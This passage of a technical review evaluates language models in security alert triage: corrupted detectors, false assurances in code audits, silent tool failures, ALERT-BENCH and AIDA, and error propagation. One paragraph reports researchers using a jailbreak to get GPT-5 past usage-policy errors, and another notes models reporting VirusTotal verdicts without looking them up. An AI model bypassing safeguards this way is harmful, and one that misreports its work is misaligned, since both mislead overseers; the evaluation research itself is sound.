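With two corrupted detectors, the fixed rule was right every time, while the models abstained on some flows or followed the wrong label. The models beat the rule only when three detectors were corrupted. The check then sometimes supported neither of the two leading labels, so the rule abstained, and the models resolved some of these cases. They led by one to eight points, but the lead was statistically significant only for Qwen when the corrupted detectors changed from flow to flow.

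The check made no mistakes on this traffic (last row of the table), which limits what these results can show, because a SOC with such a check would not need the detectors or the language model. Zhang therefore deliberately mislabeled 5% to 30% of the known flows, which reduced the check's accuracy to between 90% and 59%. When at most one detector was corrupted, CAV then became about as inaccurate as the check, because a wrong check could overrule even four correct detectors. Counting the check as a fifth vote instead gave an accuracy of at least 98% under the same conditions.

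CAV again did better than the five-way vote when two or three detectors were corrupted. With three corrupted, CAV with a language model was right on 52% to 81% of flows, depending on the noise, while the vote was right on 7% to 27%. The better design depends on how many tools are corrupted, which a SOC doesn't know in advance. In the runs with few corrupted detectors, the fixed rule failed more safely than Qwen. When the check was wrong, the rule abstained on roughly nine flows in ten, while Qwen nearly always adopted the wrong result.

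The models also misread the check when it was right. In the simpler version of CAV, they adopted a corrupted label on 100 flows, 94 of them in Llama's runs. The check favoured the true label on all 100, but in 91% of their rationales the models cited it as support for the wrong one. Zhang rewrote the prompt for his first version to state the check's result as a category, such as "supports DoS", and to require the model to repeat it before giving a verdict. Accuracy rose to between 94% and 100%. But he designed the change after seeing the failures on the test cases, and he treats the gain as a hypothesis.

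More information sometimes made the verdicts worse. In a pilot, Zhang showed the model a combined probability calculated from the tools' outputs. When three detectors were corrupted, the model followed the corrupted majority on nearly every flow. The probability looked like independent evidence but only restated the corrupted outputs.

CAV also removes only some of the excess abstention. It sent 158 of the 300 honest disagreements to the language model, and Llama abstained on 85 of them, but the fixed rule resolved at least 99% of the same flows. On ordinary traffic with no corruption, CAV consulted the model on only 0.7% of flows, so this weakness would rarely matter unless the tools were already wrong.

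### False alarms and false assurances

Zhang's accuracy figures combine two kinds of error, attacks reported as benign and benign traffic reported as an attack. Liu and Gao separated these errors in a different task, auditing C and C++ code for vulnerabilities, or flaws that an attacker could exploit. They used 916 pairs of functions from open-source projects, each made up of a vulnerable function and the developers' repaired version. Eleven model configurations from four vendors carried out 16,572 audits.

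In most of the audits, the model also received notes from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. For each risky operation, such as reading from a numbered position in a list, the notes listed which safety checks the function made and which were missing. Accuracy was only two percentage points higher with the full set of correct notes, a difference within the margin of error.

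Liu and Gao then falsified the notes in both directions. For vulnerable functions, they used false assurances that the missing check was present. One assurance was that line 12 tested whether a number was negative, when line 12 only ended the function. For repaired functions, they used false alarms that an existing check was missing or gave no protection. The model had the whole function in its prompt and could have refuted either kind of note by reading the code.

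The models detected a smaller share of vulnerable functions when given false assurances than when given true notes about the same operations. DeepSeek-chat's detection rate fell from 75% to 64%, and glm-5.2 and kimi-k3 had the largest drop, 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly lower the accuracy of any of the eleven configurations. DeepSeek-chat's accuracy on repaired functions rose from 67% to 79% because the alarm prompted it to look for the check, which it found.

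Accuracy can hide this effect in a model that calls nearly every function vulnerable, since a false alarm cannot push it much further. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its own claim:

asymmetry = (increase in "safe" verdicts under false assurances) − (increase in "vulnerable" verdicts under false alarms).

Both increases are relative to true notes about the same operations. The asymmetry is zero for a model that follows both kinds of false note equally. In seven models that Liu and Gao had not used to develop the measure, false assurances raised the share of "safe" verdicts by 0.11 on average, and false alarms lowered the share of "vulnerable" verdicts by 0.06. The mean asymmetry was +0.16 (95% confidence interval +0.10 to +0.24), and six of the seven models had a positive asymmetry. Liu and Gao wrote down their prediction before they ran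 these models, although no outside party recorded the date.

The models' answers suggest that they often didn't check the assurances. DeepSeek-chat disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it in a separate call to check each claim against the code, it refuted 79% of the claims in false alarms and 76% of those in false assurances. So it could usually refute a false assurance but seldom tried during the audit. But another model, qwen-plus, disputed false assurances slightly more often than false alarms.

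Telling the model to be careful did not reliably help. The best of the first wordings Liu and Gao tried, which presented each assurance as a claim still to be verified, raised accuracy under false assurances from 64% to 82%. On a fresh set of functions, it raised accuracy only from 38% to 45%, which could have been chance. Printing the cited line of code beside the note had no effect, even when that line contradicted the note.

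Verifying the notes in a separate call worked better. In the first call, the model compared every claim with the code and quoted the lines that confirmed or contradicted it. The audit then received the remaining notes and a list of the contradicted claims. In a test on 300 unseen pairs, with the method and predictions fixed beforehand, this raised DeepSeek-chat's accuracy under false assurances from 54% to 66% without lowering it when the notes were true. For qwen-plus, accuracy under false assurances rose from 78% to 84%, while detection of vulnerable functions with true notes fell by five points. Neither change was statistically significant. Separate verification is therefore promising, but it clearly helped only one model and doubles the number of model calls.

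### From safe code to a "clean" laptop

These results come from code auditing, so applying them to alert triage needs justification. An EDR report that a laptop is clean, like a false assurance, gives the model a reason to stop looking. Liu and Gao propose this mechanism but did not test it directly. The effect may be stronger in a SOC, because an orchestrator has to run further queries to check whether a laptop is really clean, whereas their models only had to read a function that was already in the prompt.

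In other respects, a false assurance may be less dangerous in triage than in the code study. In that study, the false assurance replaced the analyser's concern about the same operation, so nothing in the notes contradicted it. A triage case normally begins with an alert, so a "clean" report from a second tool conflicts with it. Zhang's small models tended to abstain in such conflicts rather than accept the reassuring side. The danger is probably greatest later in an investigation, when the orchestrator asks one tool about one machine and has nothing to compare the answer with.

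A "clean" report is also often less specific than the assurances in the code study, which named a check and a line. It may mean only that no rule fired or that a search returned nothing. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) describes a triage system that explicitly distinguishes an empty search result from evidence of benign activity. An orchestrator that doesn't make this distinction could treat missing data as evidence that activity is benign, even though no tool reported that.

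The direction of the error probably carries over to a SOC, but the 19-point drop itself should not. Half the functions in the code study were vulnerable, while nearly all "clean" reports in a SOC are correct, so checking every one would waste most of the effort. A SOC that can verify only some reports should therefore check the "clean" ones that would lead to a dismissal.

### Small models, synthetic faults and old traffic

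Zhang's experiment can be criticised for using small models, artificial faults and traffic from 2017. The age of the traffic matters less for the models than for the remedy, the nearest-neighbour check. The models received only labels and confidences, which would look much the same for an attack from 2026. But the check used the traffic itself, and Zhang split the data at random, so each test flow probably closely resembled some of the known flows. On live traffic, the check would be less accurate and working tools would disagree more often.

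The artificial faults could bias the results in either direction. The hardest case for any vote is when several tools give the same wrong label, which accidental faults would rarely cause. However, Zhang's corruption did not adapt to the defence, whereas a real attacker might.

The most serious objection is that Zhang tested no model above 14 billion parameters. No published study seems to have given the frontier models of 2026 contradictory outputs from security tools. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, with a benchmark of office, travel and similar tasks. It tests 17 models on pairs of tasks, where the model should complete one task and the other contains a reason to stop. In one task with conflicting evidence, a file's own data gave its version as 2024 while an official registry gave 2025.

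Conflicting evidence was the hardest of the benchmark's eight categories. On average, the models handled both halves of a pair correctly only 28% of the time, and the best, Claude Opus 4.7, did so 40% of the time. They usually failed by carrying on when they should have stopped, whereas Zhang's small models stopped when they could have reached a verdict. The prompts may explain part of the difference, because Zhang listed abstention among the permitted answers. Larger models may still resolve tool conflicts better than small ones when the evidence favours one side, but the benchmark results are no reason to assume they will notice a conflict and act on it.

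### When a single tool is silently wrong

*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) gave frontier models a harder test with a single faulty tool. The models had to count catalogue records that met two or three conditions, but the catalogue service sometimes ignored a condition and still returned a normal-looking number. Three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 reported a wrong count in 59% to 89% of these runs, and seven openly available models averaged 74%. A log search that silently ignored one of its filters would mislead an orchestrator in the same way.

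*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) reports a similar finding for corrupted web searches. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted the false result roughly half the time. Neither experiment included a second tool that contradicted the first, so both measure whether a model notices an error unprompted, which is harder than noticing a disagreement.

Models notice a fault far more easily when the tool returns an error message. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, ran six models through 1,920 trials, most of which included one broken tool call. The models treated the result as a problem in 91% of trials with an explicit error but only 59% with a plausible wrong value. Even the 59% overstates how well they detect wrong values, because they also reported problems in 27% of trials where nothing was wrong. In online shopping tasks, *RITE* (2026)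 found that silent errors cut the success rate to roughly half and did more damage than comparable explicit failures. A security tool that crashes is therefore less dangerous to an orchestrator than one that keeps returning well-formed but wrong reports.

Related research studies knowledge conflicts, in which a tool's output contradicts what the model learned in training. Deferring to the tool can be useful or harmful, and *MemToC* (2026) argues that a test has to record which source was right to tell the two apart. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, the smaller models deferred harmfully. They could answer 85% to 94% of the questions without a tool, but gave up about half of their correct answers when the tool returned a false one. In *When to Trust Tools?* (2026), by contrast, when models got a math problem wrong and their reasoning contradicted the tool, they preferred their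 own reasoning in more than half of the cases.

An orchestrator can't check a tool's report on a particular laptop against its own memory or calculations, so it is probably closer to the models that defer. The evidence on whether size helps is mixed. In *When Tools Lie* (2026), corrupted tools reduced accuracy on mathematics problems from 100% to 72% for Claude Haiku and to 82% for the more capable Claude Sonnet. In *When the Tool Decides* (2026), agreement with a tool that classifies items in a network rose from 60% to 98% as the Qwen model grew from 1.5 billion to 7 billion parameters.

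General instructions to be careful did little here too. Kraishan added a line to the prompt asking the model to check each result, but this did not improve detection. A checklist in the experiment by Dip and colleagues reduced wrong answers only from 74% to 72%. But Kraishan cites earlier work by Sun and colleagues in which a short warning helped models notice a faulty calculator, so such instructions may work for simple errors.

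Dip and colleagues had much more success by checking the tool's answer with ordinary software. The number of records that meet a condition and the number that don't must add up to the total. Suppose there are 120 records from 2024, and the service returns 120 for those with blood samples and 120 again for those without. The two counts add up to 240, so the service must have ignored the blood sample condition.

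When the models received that finding as a warning, 70% of the open models' answers were still wrong. The figure fell to 18% when the prompt also permitted the answer "cannot be determined". With both the warning and that option, the three GPT-5.6 versions ranged from 2% wrong answers to 45%. When the software withheld the faulty number, wrong answers fell to 1.7% for the open models and to between 0% and 1.4% for GPT-5.6, almost entirely because the software forced an abstention, as it had no correct number to offer. On six new types of fault, some of which were arithmetically consistent, 24.5% of the answers were still wrong.

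## How reliably language models decide which alerts to close

In any SOC that lets a language model close alerts, the model can misjudge an alert even when every tool works correctly. It may search in the wrong place, or treat a search that finds nothing as a sign that the activity was harmless.

### What reliable triage means

Triage is reliable when the system dismisses few real attacks (a low false-negative rate) and escalates no more alerts than the analysts can investigate (a manageable investigation load). A SOC needs to measure both, because a system can bring the false-negative rate to zero by escalating every alert, or the investigation load to zero by dismissing every alert. The negative predictive value, which is the share of dismissed alerts that are benign, indicates how far a SOC can trust the cases that nobody will reopen.

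Accuracy is again a poor measure of reliability. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* introduces ALERT-BENCH, a test with 1,247 alerts, of which 225 belong to an attack. A system that dismissed every alert would be 82% accurate. The best of five common ways of running a language model was 93% accurate, yet it dismissed 40% of the attack alerts. The worst was slightly less accurate than dismissing everything.

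The negative predictive value can mislead too, because it depends on what share of alerts are benign. Dismissing every alert gives 82% in this sample, but would give 99.9% in a SOC where one alert in 1,000 is real.

### Five methods, one model

ALERT-BENCH gives the model a single alert and makes it search for the rest of the evidence. The researchers replayed four days of logs from a staged attack through Wazuh, an open-source SIEM, which raised alerts on both the attack and ordinary activity. The model can look up alerts by rule, machine and time, follow a user name or address through the logs, count alerts and look for spikes. It must then escalate or dismiss the alert and cannot abstain.

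Most of the attack consisted of scanning a web server. In 126 of the 225 attack alerts, the attacker was requesting likely folder names to see which existed. Another 94 came from a scan for flaws in WordPress, a program for running websites. Three came from scans for other services and two from the attacker gaining administrator rights.

The researchers ran all five methods with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. Several values in the table are calculated from the published ones.

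| Method | How it reaches a verdict | False-negative rate | Investigation load | Dismissed alerts that were benign | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Up to three searches, then a verdict | 40.4% | 10.8% | 91.8% | 0.744 |
| ReAct | Chooses each search after seeing the last result | 51.6% | 9.9% | 89.7% | 0.625 |
| Self-Consistency | Majority of three ReAct investigations | 54.2% | 8.5% | 89.3% | 0.622 |
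| Self-Refine | Investigates, criticises its own verdict and revises it | 51.1% | 14.0% | 89.3% | 0.550 |
| Chain-of-Verification (CoVe) | Investigates, answers its own checking questions and revises | 70.2% | 10.9% | 85.8% | 0.371 |

More computation didn't produce better triage. Direct-Prompt used about 5,000 tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) per alert, while CoVe used about 33,000 and did worst.

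The methods also missed different attacks. All five missed the same 26 attack alerts, but at least one caught each of the other 199. A SOC that ran all five and escalated an alert whenever any of them did would cut the false-negative rate to 12%, but it would have an investigation load of 27% and run five times as many investigations. GPT-4.1 could therefore recognise most of the missed attacks, but whether it did depended on how the investigation went.

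### When a search finds nothing

Many of the missed attacks were dismissed after searches found nothing. When none of ReAct's searches found a record, it dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts, compared with 30.3% when at least one search found something. Four of the five methods dismissed at least 88% of attack alerts after finding nothing. But an empty result means only that no record matched the query. The model may have searched for the wrong name or too short a period, and some attacks leave no trace beyond the alert.

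Across the five methods, 1,148 dismissals followed investigations that found no records, and 211 of these (18%) were wrong because the alert was an attack. Attacks also made up 18% of the whole sample, so these dismissals were no more reliable than closing alerts at random. Dismissals after at least one successful search were wrong 9% of the time. Dismissing alerts when searches find nothing can still look successful in practice, because most alerts are benign.

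The gap between ReAct and Direct-Prompt also comes from alerts where the searches found nothing. The published rates imply that each method missed 47 attacks after finding at least one record. After finding none, ReAct missed 69 and Direct-Prompt missed 44. ReAct could search more often, but it escalated only 11.9% of attack alerts after two empty searches, compared with 86.5% when no search came back empty. The empty results may not have caused the dismissals, since the alerts that lead to empty searches may also be harder to judge.

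None of the five methods required more evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it, although an analyst normally reviews only the escalations. In four of them, the model found less evidence before dismissing an alert than before escalating one. CoVe, for example, averaged 1.7 successful searches before a dismissal and 2.6 before an escalation. Direct-Prompt showed no difference.

### Reviews that made verdicts worse

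In Self-Refine and CoVe, the model reviews its verdict with its earlier reasoning still in the prompt. Self-Refine's reviews corrected 16 wrong verdicts but changed 79 right ones to wrong. CoVe's reviews corrected 25 and changed 132 from right to wrong. Before the reviews, Self-Refine and CoVe had F1 scores of 0.665 and 0.669, both higher than ReAct's. The reviews lowered them to 0.550 and 0.371.

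The two reviews erred in opposite directions. Self-Refine mostly turned dismissals into escalations, which raised its false alarms from 8 to 65. CoVe turned many correct escalations into dismissals, which reduced the attacks it caught from 121 to 67. A simple bias towards caution or dismissal can't explain both results.

A more likely explanation is that the model had no new evidence. In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 changes, the review had found no further records, so the model had only reinterpreted the ones it already had. Liu and Gao had more success with a second call in their code audits, but that call checked each claim against the code and quoted the relevant lines, rather than asking the model whether it still agreed with its earlier answer.

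### A stricter standard for dismissal

The ALERT-BENCH researchers designed AIDA (Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis) to correct these habits. It divides the investigation among three roles, each a separate call to the language model with its own instructions. The Strategist decides what to search for and, after at most five searches, proposes a verdict with supporting evidence. The Adversary looks for errors and gaps in the proposal. The Judge then gives the final verdict or asks for another round of searches, up to a total of three rounds.

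Ordinary software, called the Executor, runs the searches and writes the results into an investigation ledger. The roles can add entries to the ledger but cannot overwrite existing ones. The Executor logs whether each search found records, found nothing or failed, so a failed search cannot be mistaken for one that found nothing. The Adversary receives the evidence and the proposed verdict but not the Strategist's reasoning, because the researchers wanted to keep the Adversary from repeating the Strategist's mistakes.

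The Judge requires concrete evidence of malicious activity to escalate an alert. To dismiss one, it requires either evidence that explains the activity as benign or a search thorough enough to justify closing the case, so an empty search is not enough on its own.

One alert was triggered by a user logging in to her mail account. The Strategist found seven logins from one internal address within three minutes, attributed them to a script, and recommended escalation with a confidence of 0.95. The Adversary's counterargument was that no login had failed, none had come from outside, and a mail program reconnecting to the server would produce the same pattern. The Judge correctly dismissed the alert as benign.

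AIDA missed seven of the 225 attacks among the 1,247 alerts, a false-negative rate of 3.1%. It escalated 18.4% of the alerts, barely more than the 18.0% that were attacks, and 99.3% of the alerts it dismissed were benign. It made about twice as many searches before dismissing an alert as before escalating one. Three of the seven missed alerts had the same log text as benign events elsewhere in the data, apart from the time and a process number, so AIDA could not have identified them as attacks from the alert alone.

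AIDA cost about $0.11 per alert, compared with less than $0.02 for Direct-Prompt. A SOC with 5,000 alerts a day would spend roughly $545 a day on AIDA or $80 on Direct-Prompt.

### Where the improvement came from

In this test, the Strategist alone reduced the missed attacks to seven. Adding the Adversary and the Judge did not reduce them further, but it cut the false alarms from 43 to 12. The Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, each time correctly dismissing a benign alert that the Strategist had wanted to escalate. It never escalated an attack that the Strategist had proposed to dismiss, and it never asked for a second round.

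The reason the Strategist did so much better than ReAct is less clear, since both used GPT-4.1, the same search functions and at most five searches. The most likely explanation is the Strategist's instructions, which are to try other searches when the first ones find little and not to treat a lack of further events as evidence that an alert is benign. According to the same instructions, the alert's own text may be the only sign of a scanning attack. This advice fits the sample very well because 223 of the 225 attack alerts came from scanning.

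The researchers had refined the instructions on 170 other alerts from the same four days. They published AIDA's instructions but not those of the five other methods. They also didn't report how Direct-Prompt would do with the same advice, so a few well-chosen sentences in the prompt might achieve much of what AIDA does.

A smaller experiment on 300 of the alerts, 54 of them attacks, supports this reading. The researchers removed one or two roles at a time and let the last remaining role give the verdict.

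| Roles | Attacks missed | False alarms | F1 | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist | 4 | 5 | 0.917 | 6,737 |
| Strategist, Adversary | 3 | 9 | 0.895 | 14,589 |
| Strategist, Judge | 2 | 4 | 0.946 | 15,383 |
| Strategist, Adversary, Judge | 4 | 1 | 0.952 | 36,988 |

The Strategist alone missed no more attacks than the full system and used less than a fifth of the tokens. F1 fell when the Adversary made the final decision instead of a separate Judge, which was the only statistically significant difference from the full system. A role assigned to look for faults probably shouldn't also make the final decision.

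The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of roles. On the same 300 alerts, the full system had an F1 of 0.952 with Qwen3.5 9B, a small model that anyone can download, but only 0.098 with Llama 3.1 8B, which is about the same size. GPT-4.1 also scored 0.952. The much larger GPT-OSS 120B missed 21 of the 54 attacks, while Gemma4 31B missed none but raised 31 false alarms. Llama 3.1 8B was also one of the two main models in Zhang's experiment with corrupted detectors, so some of the failures there may reflect that model's weakness rather than a weakness of language models in general.

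### A filter with two rules

A much simpler method would have scored higher than AIDA on this sample. One of Wazuh's rules fires when a web server answers a request with an error, and another fires when the same source causes such errors repeatedly. These two rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the benign ones. A filter that escalated only those alerts would have an F1 of 0.99. It would catch 220 attack alerts with no false alarms, whereas AIDA caught 218 with 12 false alarms.

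The comparison is unfair to AIDA, because choosing the two rules requires knowing the answers, and AIDA had no such rules. The filter would also send analysts many harmless alerts on a busy public site, since web servers return errors when visitors follow broken links or mistype an address. Still, engineers in a working SOC can look for similar shortcuts in past cases, and a language model is worth its cost only if it does better than the shortcuts they find.

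The two rules also limit what the sample can show about how well models investigate. If the type of alert almost completely determines the right verdict, a model can score well by recognising scans, without weighing any evidence from its searches. The test contains very few cases where the same rule fired on both attacks and benign activity, which are the cases that take up analysts' time.

The 225 attack alerts also came from one campaign, so an analyst who received the 134 that Direct-Prompt escalated would almost certainly have noticed the scan. A missed alert does the most damage when an attack produces only one, as the cryptocurrency-mining insider in the Illinois data did. Outside the web scans, ALERT-BENCH has five attack alerts, and AIDA caught one, in which the attacker gained administrator rights. Five alerts are too few for a conclusion, but they give no reason to assume that AIDA's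 97% recall extends beyond web scanning.

The researchers also ran AIDA on a second staged attack without changing its instructions. This attack was more varied and included password cracking, remote control of a server and data theft. Of the 337 alerts, 20 came from the attack. AIDA caught 19 of them and raised two false alarms, for an F1 of 0.927. This is better evidence than the first result that its approach works on new cases. But with only 20 attack alerts, the true recall could plausibly be between 76% and 99%. The researchers did not report results by rule or for the five simpler methods on this attack, so it is unclear how hard the alerts were to classify.

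All three roles failed on the one missed attack. The Strategist searched for a web address that the attacker had requested only once during a scan, and it found only the original alert. A search for other requests from the same source might have revealed the scan. The Adversary and the Judge accepted the dismissal because neither can run searches and nothing in the ledger contradicted it.

If AIDA kept its error rates from the main test in a SOC with 10,000 alerts a day, ten of them from real attacks, it would escalate about 127 alerts a day and miss an attack alert roughly once every three days. Only about one escalation in 13 would be a real attack, but most SOCs would welcome having so few alerts to review. It is still unclear whether the error rates would hold on a real network.

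### One case, a hundred times

In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2025) gave the model less freedom. In their workflow, software first counts the logged events and lists the most frequent rules and addresses. In its first call, the model chooses up to four prepared queries, may write one of its own, and must pick keywords for a text search. Software runs these with strict limits on what a query may do. In a second call, the model summarises the results. In a third, it uses the summary to give a verdict of malicious, benign or uncertain, and can also send the case back for one more pass.

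The researchers invented an alert that read only "Suspicious behaviour" and paired it with two half-hour stretches of logs from the same web server. One stretch covered part of a staged attack, and the other covered a quiet period. Four models investigated each stretch 100 times. The table shows how often each model gave each verdict.

| Model | Attack: malicious | Attack: benign | Attack: uncertain | Quiet: malicious | Quiet: benign | Quiet: uncertain |
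|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 94 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 89 | 10 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81 | 4 | 15 | 0 | 52 | 48 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Qwen3 30B | 95 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 85 | 14 |

For comparison, the same models also gave a verdict from the alert and the initial overview alone. In 400 runs on the attack, they called it benign 136 times, were uncertain 264 times, and never identified it as an attack. With the workflow, they called it benign only seven times. The gain shows how much the models need the logs, but it doesn't show that this workflow is a good way to provide them, because the models without it couldn't search the logs. A fairer comparison would have been with a model that had free access to the same logs, like Direct-Prompt in ALERT-BENCH.

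A low false-negative rate is not enough, because a model must also close harmless cases. GPT-5-mini recognised the attack every time, but it was always uncertain about the quiet period, so an analyst would have had to open every case. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, would have closed 89 of the 100 harmless cases and never dismissed the attack.

The 800 runs with the workflow cover only two situations, so they measure how consistently a model handles those two. A model that recognises one attack in 95 of 100 runs might not recognise 95 of 100 different attacks. This attack was also easy to find. The logs contained 286 failed logins for a single user, and the instructions listed repeated login failures as a sign of attack and suggested "failure" as a search term. A model could pass this test every time and still miss any attacker who logs in with a stolen password at the first attempt.

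### What other benchmarks ask of the model

Other benchmarks differ in how much evidence they supply. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) introduced SIABench, which pairs each alert with a recording of about 10,000 packets of the relevant network traffic. The model can examine the recording with the usual command-line tools and must decide whether the alert is real.

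When given the evidence, strong models did very well. GPT-5 was right on 98 of 100 alerts in a balanced set, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 96. In a second set, with 30 false alerts and five real ones, GPT-5 was right on 34 of 35. Accuracy can again be misleading in this set, because a system that dismissed every alert would be right on 30. DeepSeek-Reasoner was also right on 30, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 31.

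The task is easier than triage in a SOC for two reasons. The model doesn't have to find the right evidence, so it is much less likely to be misled by a search that returns nothing. The researchers also separated attack traffic from benign traffic before cutting it into pieces, so a model could often answer by checking whether a recording contained any attack. In a real network, attack traffic is mixed with benign traffic.

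Jajodia and colleagues also tested longer investigations, with 229 questions about 25 incidents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best. It answered about 82% of the questions in an average incident correctly, but got every question right in only eight of the 25 incidents. GPT-4o, from 2024, did so in three. This progress suggests that ALERT-BENCH's results for GPT-4.1 understate what newer models can do. It doesn't show that newer models interpret empty searches any better, because SIABench hardly tests that.

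Some of the tasks triggered usage-policy errors in GPT-5, and the researchers completed those tasks only with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's restrictions. A SOC that depends on a model for triage would have to know beforehand which investigations will trigger such errors.

ExCyTIn-Bench is closer to ALERT-BENCH in that the model has to search tables of security logs for evidence, but it scores the model's answer to a question about an attack, as *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* explains. A model can answer such questions well and still close the wrong alerts, because the question already implies that there is something to find.

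At the other extreme, a model may get only the alert. In *Possibilities and limitations of using large language models (LLMs) for alert classification*, Rieger, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 178 alerts from a laboratory network at the University of Gloucestershire, one at a time, with a two-sentence instruction. The models had to decide whether each alert was real and rate its priority as low, medium, high or critical. Several caught most of the real attacks, but a linear support vector machine had the best F1. This is a simple classifier that needs little computing power and learns a dividing line between two classes from labelled examples. Like the two-rule filter, this result suggests that much of the triage in laboratory data doesn't need a language model, provided someone has labelled enough alerts.

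The models did much worse at setting priorities. They often caught the urgent alerts but marked many others as urgent too. This may be partly because the answer key based the correct priority on the severity level Wazuh had assigned. The key rated 136 of the 178 alerts as low priority, but 104 of the 178 were simulated attacks. At least 62 attacks were therefore keyed as low priority, and a model that rated one of them higher was marked wrong. Rieger and colleagues chose this key because it is objective and easy to reproduce, but it measures agreement with Wazuh rather than how urgent an alert is.

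Elastic, which sells a SIEM, designed its benchmark to test how models use their tools. More than two dozen models received the same 21 requests about one simulated break-in, from triaging an alert to opening a case and notifying the person on call. The benchmark records every tool call, and a judge scores each result from 1 to 10 with the model's identity hidden. An answer produced without the required tool calls gets at most 6 points, however plausible it is. Elastic set this limit because some models reported a VirusTotal verdict without looking it up. Scoring only the final answer would reward such a guess whenever it was right.

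Elastic found that no model was best at everything and that the ranking changed with the type of task. But its benchmark is a weak test of deciding which alerts to close, because the break-in is always real and a model that escalated everything would rarely be wrong. One request tells the model not to escalate if the activity is benign, but the right answer is still to escalate. The "malicious" file is also a harmless test file that antivirus engines flag by convention. A model that recognised it would have good reason to call it harmless, but would lose points for doing so.

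The benchmark closest to daily work comes from *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025). It uses several thousand recorded investigations from working SOCs, covering cloud logins, file sharing, laptops and other sources. The right answer for each alert is what the SOC decided at the time about whether it needed action. The data is realistic, but the answers are less certain, since the analysts in Moosmann and colleagues' study were right on 83% of their alerts.

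CORTEX divides the work among several agents, as AIDA does, and its approach falls somewhere between a playbook and a free investigation. One agent assigns the alert to one or more of seven workflows, such as suspicious logins or newly created accounts. Others gather the evidence for each workflow and apply written criteria, such as whether two logins took place more than 500 miles apart in too short a time. A final agent combines the findings and escalates the alert if those from any workflow warrant it.

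CORTEX had an F1 of 0.78 on the alerts that needed action, compared with 0.66 for a single model with the same tools. Its false-positive rate was 14%, down from the single model's 25%, but its median time per alert was two and a half minutes, up from 45 seconds. The results table leaves out recall, so it doesn't show how many alerts that needed action CORTEX would have closed. Four of the seven researchers work for Fluency Security, a security vendor.

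Even so, the gap between 0.78 on alerts from real organisations and AIDA's 0.958 on a staged attack is a reason not to rely on laboratory scores. The two figures come from different systems and data, so they can't be compared precisely. But real alerts include many benign triggers that no one can resolve without local knowledge, and ALERT-BENCH has few of those. The investigations in CORTEX were also recordings, so analysts had already decided every case before a model was given it.

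## How one error passes from stage to stage

In systems such as AIDA and CORTEX, each call to the language model depends on the output of earlier calls. Error propagation occurs when a wrong output at one stage causes a later stage to make an error it would have avoided with correct input. This differs from independent errors, which accumulate in longer chains because more stages can go wrong.

### Five stages at 97%

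Suppose an investigation has five stages: writing the queries, summarising the results, scoring the risk, reviewing the case and giving the verdict. If each stage is right 97% of the time when its input is correct, and no stage corrects an earlier error, the whole chain is right in about 86% of cases (0.97⁵) and wrong in roughly one in seven.

A real chain can do better than this, because a later stage may catch an earlier error. If each later stage repairs a share *c* of the wrong cases it receives, the accuracy after that stage is

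0.97 × (accuracy before it) + *c* × (1 − accuracy before it).

The five stages are right 88% of the time with a repair rate of 10%, and 94% with a rate of 50%.

A real chain can also do worse. Engineers may have measured the 97% separately for each stage, with complete inputs. If the verdict stage is right only 85% of the time when it receives a summary instead of the full records, the chain's accuracy drops to 75%. Stages added as checks may also contribute little, because a reviewer that shares a model, a context or a source with the stage it reviews tends to repeat that stage's errors. If all the later stages do this, the repair rate approaches zero, and the accuracy of a chain designed for 94% falls back to 86%.

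### Searching the wrong machine

Office networks often assign the same address to different computers during a day. If the orchestrator looks up the finance laptop's address but searches a time window that is an hour too late, it may retrieve the ordinary traffic of a colleague's laptop. The records are genuine, so the orchestrator can summarize them accurately and reason soundly from them, but its verdict of "benign" applies to the wrong computer.

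A time window that is too narrow can do similar damage. The workflow that Eilertsen and colleagues tested searches from 25 minutes before the alert to five minutes after it, and the model cannot change that window. When the verdict stage requests more evidence, the next pass covers the same half hour. If the thief copied the passwords an hour before the alert, no stage can find the record of it. The database queries also return at most five rows each, and some of them rank addresses by number of alerts. The address of an attacker who connected only once could easily fall outside the top five.

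A reviewer that cannot run searches is unlikely to notice such an error, which is why AIDA's reviews did not catch the attack AIDA missed in its second test. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* reports that in AIDA's main test, only ten of the 225 attack investigations included a search that returned no results, but those ten accounted for four of the seven missed attacks.

### Summaries that leave out the decisive record

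Most summaries are lossy, which means a reader cannot use them to recover everything in the original. The loss matters more when the next stage receives only the summary, as the verdict stage does in Eilertsen and colleagues' workflow.

Suppose the finance laptop's records contain 400 routine web requests and one line showing that a script opened the browser's saved passwords. A summary that mentions normal browsing and an upload to a storage service contains no false statement, but it omits the one record that distinguishes a theft from a backup, so the verdict stage will probably dismiss the alert. The workflow's instruction not to invent data does not prevent such omissions.

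A summary can also pass on a conclusion along with the evidence. In one run that Eilertsen and colleagues describe, the summary included a recommendation that the verdict be malicious. The recommendation was correct, but a wrong one would have reached the verdict stage in the same way.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Some stages turn evidence into a score, such as a risk rating or a probability. The score contains no new information, but a later stage may count it as another finding. On the finance laptop, the independent feed match multiplied the odds of an attack by 100, which raised the probability from 2.7% to 73%. If a scoring stage converts the match into a "high risk" rating, and the verdict stage counts both the rating and the match, the verdict stage multiplies the odds by 100 again and the probability rises to 99.6%. Zhang's models made a similar mistake when they received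 a combined probability.

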